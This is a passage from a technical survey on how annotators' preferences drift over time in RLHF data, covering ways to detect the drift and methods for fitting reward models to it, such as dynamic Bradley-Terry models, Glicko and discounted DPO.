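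The pooled model treats a tired annotator's lower precision as a weaker preference. Working speed does not reliably indicate when precision is falling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but agreement dropped most sharply after the annotators had stopped speeding up.

Practice can also improve labels. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts on social influence before and after the main task. Their later labels agreed only modestly with their earlier ones (0.44, where 1 is perfect). Some of the changes may be improvements, since people who learned from the task would label some texts differently.

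Fatigue mostly adds noise to labels, but an annotator's state could also bias them in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such a response by $\delta$, the overall rate of choosing it rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53%, and the pooled reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12.

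Training can magnify this small shift. In the ideal solution to the training objective, the shift multiplies the odds of writing the favoured response by $e^{0.12/\tau}$, which is 3.3 if the penalty weight $\tau$ is 0.1. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias.

The paper's algebra follows from its assumptions, but the paper contains no data from annotators. The values of $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrative, and most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study of the emotional language of public models, but they accept that it couldn't show that annotators' states caused that language. A direct test would need records of what each annotator saw and when, which AI companies rarely publish.

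### Changes over weeks and months

A preference that changes right after an experience may soon change back. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing feelings with an AI made participants more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next conversation. Participants made that choice immediately afterwards, so the researchers added a month-long study to look for a lasting effect.

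*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that preferences shift in a consistent direction over time. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to a randomly assigned version of one model. The versions differed in how inclined they were to seek a relationship with the user. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points.

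The models stayed the same and the assignment was random, so neither newer models nor a different initial mix of people explains the decline. Helpfulness ratings barely changed, which makes general fatigue an unlikely explanation. Labels collected after one short conversation would have overstated how engaging people would later find the friendlier versions. But the study used ratings, and each person saw only one version, so it doesn't show how often anyone would have reversed a pairwise choice.

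In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes from Arena's public records, on pairs of models whose versions didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters said both answers were bad in 17.1% of votes on average, and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes by the same person, it rose by 1.90 points a month. First-time voters who arrived later were also harsher. Controlling for the type of prompt and conversation lowered the overall estimate only to 1.57 points a month.

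The ranking of models hardly changed, and among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Voters may reject both answers when neither meets some threshold, and raising that threshold doesn't change which answer is better. An annotator's generosity cancels out of a comparison in the same way, because it applies to both answers. The stable ranking is reassuring for reward models trained on pairs, but less so for those trained on absolute ratings.

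The data have some limits. Arena identifies voters by network address, which several people may share. The models were fixed, but the prompts and responses were new each time. An average that stays flat over time could also hide groups whose tastes moved in opposite directions.

### Separating drift from noise

To separate the two, a developer can have the same people answer the same comparison twice in each of two periods. Two answers in one period measure persistent disagreement, and the second period adds a test of change. Let annotator $s$ choose the first response with probability $p_{s1}$ in the first period and $p_{s2}$ in the second. If the answers are otherwise independent, two answers from the same period differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and answers from different periods differ with probability $p_{s1}+p_{s2}-2p_{s1}p_{s2}$. Averaging over people and subtracting gives

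$$D_{\text{across}} - \tfrac12\,(D_1 + D_2) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[(p_{s1}-p_{s2})^2\big],$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the rates at which people contradict themselves within each period, and $D_{\text{across}}$ is the rate across periods. If people contradict themselves 32% of the time within a day and 36% of the time across two weeks, the excess is 0.04, so choice probabilities have typically moved by $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. Keswani and colleagues' repeated comparisons have the structure this calculation needs.

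The excess could still come from temporary moods. With three or more periods, an analyst can check whether it grows with the interval between labels. It should grow if preferences drift gradually and stay flat if each day's mood is independent. The analyst may also mistake the effect of annotators forgetting their earlier answers for drift.

The direction of label changes can also help distinguish drift from noise. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked phrases as annoying or not, with hidden repeats. One switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. The other switched to "annoying" twice and never away from it, but two changes are too few to support a conclusion. Timestamps gave clearer evidence of a shift, because the second annotator's overall rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0%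 between batches labelled on different days and was flat within each batch.

Detecting modest drift takes many repeats. As a basic check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each annotator's items repeats, with at least 15 to 20 per person. Twenty repeats give an estimate of one person's self-contradiction rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to catch someone clicking at random. Reliably detecting a rise in self-contradiction from 32% to 36% would take roughly 2,200 repeats at each interval, or about 110 people with 20 each. For the most important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks.

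Fixed anchor comparisons, which use the same prompt and responses throughout a project, show whether newer responses caused a shift in labels. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a looser version with fixed pairs of models. They estimated each month's change in voters' harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it from the votes on a given model. This reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

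Combining anchors with annotator IDs and timestamps gives each cause a different pattern:

| Cause | Pattern in the labels |
|---|---|
| People change their minds | The same people answer anchors differently, and the change lasts |
| State changes within a session | Answers to anchors vary with time since the session began, and recover after a break |
| Instructions or interface change | Many people's answers to anchors jump on the date of the change |
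| Different people label | Returning annotators answer anchors as before, but the overall share moves |
| Responses change | Answers to anchors stay the same, but answers to new comparisons shift |

A developer also needs to log each change to the instructions and avoid changing them on the day new annotators start. If both happen at once, the developer can separate the two effects only by using the returning annotators' answers.

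## Fitting Bradley-Terry models to changing preferences

Once repeated comparisons show that people's preferences have moved, a developer can let the reward depend on the date $t$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big).$$

Letting the reward change over time gives every date its own Bradley-Terry model. Without a further assumption, comparisons from one date provide no information about the reward on any other, and a single date may have very few comparisons. If it has only one, the best-fitting reward puts the winner infinitely far ahead of the loser. The analyst therefore has to assume something about how fast the reward can change, and the available methods differ mainly in this assumption.

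The model still can't show whether people have become harder to please overall, because a constant added to every reward cancels.

### Kernel smoothing

One option is to assume that choice probabilities change gradually, so that comparisons from nearby dates are almost as useful as those from the date of interest. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, estimate the rewards at date $t$ in three steps:

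1. Give each comparison a weight $K\big((t_i - t)/b\big)$, where $t_i$ is its date, $K$ is a bell-shaped curve (the kernel) and $b$ is the bandwidth.
2. Fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted comparisons.
3. Rank the items by their fitted rewards, and repeat for the next date.

With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of four weeks, a comparison made four weeks from the date the model is fitted for gets 61% of the weight of one made on that date, and a comparison made eight weeks away gets 14%.

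Smoothing also makes the fit possible. A Bradley-Terry model with a separate reward for each item has a finite solution only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A single week of data often doesn't meet this condition. Because a Gaussian kernel gives every comparison some weight, the smoothed data meet it whenever the full dataset does.

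The bandwidth trades lag against noise. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses every week, and the true reward difference is near zero but rising by 0.02 a week. To keep the arithmetic simple, replace the bell curve with a window that weights the most recent weeks equally:

| Weeks in the window | Error from lag | Standard error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
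| 6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Estimates lag most at the latest date, usually the one a developer cares about, because there are no later comparisons to offset the earlier ones. In the middle of the record, earlier comparisons understate a rising reward and later ones overstate it, so the errors cancel out if the drift is steady.

Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth that best predicts held-out comparisons, leaving out one at a time. A developer who will use the reward in the future should instead choose the bandwidth that best predicts each month from the months before it, since that test includes the lag between collecting comparisons and using the reward.

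Estimates converge more slowly when the model allows preferences to change. With the best bandwidth, the error is roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons per item, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a fixed reward.

In simulations with 50 items, 50 dates and one comparison of each pair per date, the smoothed rankings were wrong by 2.29 places on average, compared with 3.75 for separate fits at each date. When the simulated probabilities didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average errors were 5.48 places for the smoothed rankings and 10.70 for the separate fits. The simulated preferences changed smoothly, as the method assumes.

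### A faster method using a random walk

Refitting the model for every date takes a lot of computing. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fit with a random walk among the items. From item $i$, the walk moves to item $j$ with probability $1/n$ times the kernel-weighted share of comparisons between $i$ and $j$ that $j$ won, where $n$ is the number of items. Otherwise it stays at $i$. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run, which is higher for items that win more.

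For data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, these scores are proportional to $e^{r_i}$, because

$$e^{r_i}\,\sigma(r_j - r_i) = e^{r_j}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

With scores of this form, the walk moves from $i$ to $j$ as often as it moves from $j$ to $i$. For example, if there are only two items and one wins 73% of the weighted comparisons, the walk spends 73% of its time on that item and 27% on the other. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, which is the correct reward difference.

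A new comparison changes the probabilities for only two items, so a few matrix operations update all the scores. Tian and colleagues also derive confidence intervals. For instance, they estimate that at the end of the 2017–18 basketball season the Golden State Warriors had a 51% chance of beating the Houston Rockets, with an interval from 46% to 57%.

They then forecast 3,690 games from the last three seasons in their data, using only earlier results. A model with fixed team strengths picked the winner 59.3% of the time. The random walk scored 63.0% with a bandwidth of a tenth of a season, 63.8% with one season and 61.7% with a season and a half. Elo ratings scored 63.6%. Allowing for change clearly helped, but the lead over Elo is only about ten games and depends on choosing the best of four bandwidths using the same games.

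Both kernel methods give each item its own score, so they suit items that appear in many comparisons, such as teams or language models on a leaderboard. For responses that appear only once, a developer can fit a reward computed from features and multiply each comparison's log-likelihood by its kernel weight.

### Carrying uncertainty forward

State-space models treat the reward as a hidden quantity that takes a small random step between dates. The typical step size reflects how fast the analyst thinks preferences change. If the step size is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, as *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) points out.

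Exact calculations for such models are slow when there are tens of thousands of players. Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, gives a quick approximation that doesn't need repeated fitting. The resulting Glicko system stores a rating for each chess player and a ratings deviation (RD), which measures how uncertain the rating is. Between rating periods the uncertainty grows:

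$$\mathrm{RD}_{\text{new}} = \min\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{RD}^2 + c^2},\; 350\Big),$$

where $c$ sets how quickly old results go stale. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, explains that players with a large deviation typically see large changes in their ratings.

The same rule works for reward differences. Suppose an estimated difference of 1.0 has a standard error of 0.1, and each month without new labels adds 0.01 to its variance. After three months the standard error is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.03} = 0.2$. If new labels then give an estimate of 0.4, also with a standard error of 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.7. An analyst who assumed the difference was fixed would have kept the first standard error at 0.1 and got 0.88.

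Glicko processes each result once, in order. Rémi Coulom's Whole-History Rating instead finds the most probable path of every player's strength over time given all the games so far, so a later game can change the estimate of how strong an earlier opponent was. In Coulom's experiments, it predicted results better than the Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill rating systems and methods that discount old games. Whole-History Rating takes more computing, but adding a game still takes less than a thousandth of a second.

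### Discounting old comparisons

The simplest way to keep a reward model up to date is to give old comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, minimise

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest date, $T-1$, get full weight. This is a kernel that looks only backwards, and Tian and colleagues trace its use in rating to a 2011 paper by McHale and Morton. To train a language model directly, Son and colleagues replace the reward with the one implied by direct preference optimization, which gives the loss of non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO):

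$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\,\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary DPO.

Take a discount of 0.95 and one comparison per step, with a long record. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as precise, is

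$$\frac{\big(\sum_k \gamma^k\big)^2}{\sum_k \gamma^{2k}} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1.95}{0.05} = 39.$$

The average lag behind the latest comparison is $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 19$ steps. If a reward difference rises by 0.01 per step, the estimate therefore stays about 0.19 too low for as long as the rise continues.

Collecting more comparisons per step doesn't reduce the lag. With 100 comparisons per step, the standard error falls from 0.32 to 0.03, but the estimate is still 0.19 too low. A discount of 0.8 would then work better, with an error of 0.04 from lag and a standard error of 0.07. Fitting a straight-line trend along with the current reward removes the lag under steady drift, but at a discount of 0.95 it cuts the effective sample from 39 comparisons to about 16.

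Choosing a discount also means assuming how fast preferences change. When rewards are close and there is one comparison per step, a discount of 0.95 gives about the same estimates as a state-space model in which the reward difference changes at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10.

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for language models that choose responses using a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. It bounds how far the trained model's expected reward, by today's preferences, falls short of the best achievable. Let $B_T$ be a limit on the total distance that the true weights travel over the whole period. With $n$ comparisons and the discount

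$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}},$$

the shortfall is at most of order $d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed $B_T$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times under standard results for fixed preferences.

The developer has to know $B_T$ in advance, and the comparisons must be spread fairly evenly over time. The guarantee is also of little use under steady drift, because if the weights keep moving at the same speed, $B_T$ grows in proportion to the length of the record and the bound gets larger as data accumulate.

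### Sudden and gradual change

After a sudden change, a discounted fit catches up, because the weight on the old comparisons shrinks with every new step. The table shows how quickly this happens with a discount of 0.95 and a record of 100 steps:

| Steps since the change | Share of comparisons made since then | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 93% |
| 35 | 35% | 84% |
| 20 | 20% | 65% |

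In one of Son and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 7B, one reward model labelled the comparisons before the change and a different one labelled those after it. In the most extreme version, the two disagreed about every pair. When the change came late in that version, ordinary DPO learned the outdated preferences because they made up most of the data, but NS-DPO still predicted the new ones more than half the time. Across this experiment and a similar one, NS-DPO beat methods that ignore dates by up to 20 points. It performed about the same as DPO when at most 70% of the labels changed, or none did.

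The experiment on gradual change started with survey answers from the United States and shifted them step by step towards those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore dates. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

In a third dataset, the labels moved gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and NS-DPO beat DPO by more than ten points. The paper's formula for this shift seems to contain a mistake, because as printed it makes the labels switch abruptly to safety, return gradually to helpfulness and then switch abruptly to safety again. For the version with a sudden change, the team set the discount using the true date of the change, which a developer might not know.

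The team simulated all of this drift by assigning dates to existing prompts. The experiments show that discounting can recover from large, known changes, but not that preferences in real datasets change enough to need it.

If a developer knows the date of a sudden change, such as a rewrite of the instructions, a window that starts on that date is a natural alternative. In a small simulation by Son and colleagues, a window of the right length matched NS-DPO but took more training steps.

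### When people change in different ways

A single reward fitted to everyone's discounted labels can't represent annotators whose preferences change in opposite directions. Fitting a separate reward to each person's discounted labels would capture these changes, but most people supply few labels. For the median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset, multiplying a label's weight by 0.95 for each later comparison would cut the effective sample size from 67 to about 37.

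*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes updating easier by reusing the part of the model that takes the most work to fit, a small set of shared reward functions. As in the low-rank models described earlier, each person has their own weights on these functions. A jury of the resulting personal reward models ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer recruits new participants, asks them a small selection of the original questions, fits only their weights, and adds them to the pool of potential jurors.

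The pipeline doesn't refit the original annotators, so it tracks the population's preferences without showing whether individuals changed their minds or different people replaced them. It also can't represent a new taste that can't be expressed as a combination of the old reward functions.

To stop old jurors from accumulating, Freedman proposes keeping only those recruited in the last $\omega$ periods. If the distribution of tastes moves by at most $\delta$ per period, the jury's distance from the current population is at most

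$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

The last term is the lag of an equally weighted window. A shorter window reduces this lag but includes fewer jurors, which increases the sampling error. That error can shrink very slowly as jurors are added. With six shared reward functions, Freedman's rate implies that halving the error could take more than 32 times as many jurors.

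Freedman illustrated the pipeline with invented annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose weights on six moral values were set by hand. The rewards fitted for these annotators ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. On questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, a jury drawn equally from all three centuries never favoured the twenty-first-century jury's usual choice under any of four voting rules. This shows why removing old jurors could matter, but Freedman didn't test the moving window itself.

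### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting also throws away information that is still correct. Someone who starts to prefer longer answers probably still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to discard only the outdated part of a user's preferences. The system repeatedly picks one of several responses for a user and receives a score only for that response, so it has to decide when to try a response whose score is uncertain.

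It tracks its recent errors for each user $s$:

$$\varepsilon_s^{\text{new}} = 0.3\,\varepsilon_s + 0.7\,|\text{actual score} - \text{predicted score}|.$$

If a user's average error has been 0.1 and a change of taste causes an error of 0.6, the average jumps to 0.45. The system then explores more for that user by adding a larger bonus to responses whose scores are uncertain.

The system also keeps a matrix $A^{-1}$ that records how uncertain it is about each direction in feature space. Every observation normally reduces the uncertainty in the direction $g$ of the chosen response's features. If the error is larger than the user's recent average, PEARL puts some uncertainty back:

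$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + 0.01 \times (\text{error})^2\, g g^\top.$$

After 100 observations in one direction with $g$ of length 1, the uncertainty in that direction is about 0.0099. An error of 0.6 raises it by 0.0036, which has the same effect as removing 27 of the 100 observations. Uncertainty in independent directions does not change. This step affects only which responses the system tries, and the system learns the new taste by retraining on recent scores.

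Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM by reversing the scores of some users after the initial training. The table shows the average score of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Users reversed | PEARL | PEARL without forgetting | Updates without exploring | No updates | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
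| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When half the users' preferences were reversed, updating the model raised the score by 6 points compared with not updating it, and selective forgetting added another 2.5 points. The best method that discarded everything older than a fixed window scored only 0.560. With no reversals, PEARL scored 0.681 and its version without exploration scored 0.684.

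This simulated change doesn't closely match the problem PEARL is meant to solve. Reversing all of a user's scores reverses every taste, including any preference for accuracy. The results therefore show that the method can handle some users' tastes reversing completely, but not that it can preserve the parts of a person's taste that stay the same. The experiment also used only interactions with widely spread scores, about 18% of the total, and its updates were based on scores rather than pairwise choices.

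### Conditional likelihood under change

Conditioning on how often an annotator picks the first response removes a position habit only if the habit is the same in every comparison the analyst groups together. Suppose it is $h_s$ in comparison 1 and $h_s + \kappa$ in comparison 2. Given exactly one "first" pick, the probability that it was in comparison 1 is

$$\sigma(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2 - \kappa).$$

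Only the constant part of the habit cancels, so a change in the habit still affects the probability. With reward differences of 1 and 0.2 and $\kappa = 0.5$, the probability is 57% instead of 69%. A reward that changes for everyone does not cause this problem, because we can compute $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ with the reward at their respective dates.

Pairing comparisons made close together leaves less time for the habit to change, but makes it more likely that one answer affects the next. For example, someone who has just picked the first response may be reluctant to pick it again. Economists use a dynamic logit model for such choices, with log-odds

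$$\Delta_t + h_s + \rho\, c_{t-1},$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is 1 if the previous pick was "first" and 0 otherwise. The total number of "first" picks is no longer enough to remove $h_s$. With four consecutive comparisons, an analyst can instead condition on the first and last answers and on there being exactly one "first" pick in the middle two. If comparisons 3 and 4 have the same reward difference, then

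$$P(\text{it was comparison 2} \mid c_1, c_4, \text{exactly one in the middle}) = \sigma\big(\Delta_2 - \Delta_3 + \rho\,(c_1 - c_4)\big).$$

If $\Delta_2 - \Delta_3 = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the probability is 69% when the first and last answers were the same, 79% when only the first answer was a "first" pick, and 57% when only the last answer was. An analyst who keeps only annotators whose first and last answers match doesn't need to know $\rho$, but discards more data.

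In *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018) credit Chamberlain (1985) and Honoré and Kyriazidou (2000) with showing that conditioning can work in models of this kind. They extend conditioning to people who consider the future consequences of their choices, such as a user who picks a response to influence what the chatbot does later. If only the previous choice matters, conditioning works under the same requirements as before. If it also matters how long someone has kept making the same choice, the data no longer determine some of the parameters.

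The habit doesn't generally cancel when each choice affects which responses annotators compare next, because the two possible orders of answers then involve different comparisons. This happened with Anthropic's crowdworkers, whose conversations continued from the response they picked. Pairing labels from separate conversations should avoid most of this problem.

Few models have a useful sufficient statistic. For example, conditioning on one provides no information in a dynamic logit model where each choice depends on the previous two. Dobronyi, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, instead work out every restriction that the model places on the data regardless of how personal effects are distributed. When these restrictions don't determine a parameter exactly, they still give a range of possible values.

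### Should a model follow every change?

A reward fitted mostly to recent labels is sensitive to noise. With a discount of 0.5 and one comparison per step, the effective sample size is only three comparisons, so the fitted reward would swing widely even if nobody's preferences changed.

Discounting older data also makes manipulation easier. With daily steps and a discount of 0.95, the latest 14 steps carry about half the weight however long the record is, so a group that submits very many labels for two weeks could outweigh years of earlier data. A chatbot trained on its users' recent choices might also change what they want, and then learn from the preferences it helped to create.

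Recent preferences aren't necessarily better considered than older ones. They may be passing enthusiasms, like the early appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' month-long study. Son and colleagues acknowledge that NS-DPO treats present preferences as the most important, and that future users will get a model fitted to past preferences. They cite Carroll and colleagues (2024), who describe several other possible goals when preferences change.

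Freedman replies that refusing to update is also risky. If researchers in 1956 had built a widely used AI and aligned it with the values of their time, people today would find those values repressive, and the system's continued use would hold back further moral change. Freedman calls this value lock-in. The pipeline adapts to whatever the new participants prefer, whether their preferences reflect moral progress or decline.

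The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because value lock-in happens over decades, while noise, manipulation and passing moods mostly matter over days or weeks. A developer can use a long memory by default and shorten it only when a change persists and also shows up when returning annotators repeat a fixed set of anchor comparisons. This would delay the response to a real change by a few months, which does little harm for most tastes but could be too slow when new facts make an old answer dangerous.
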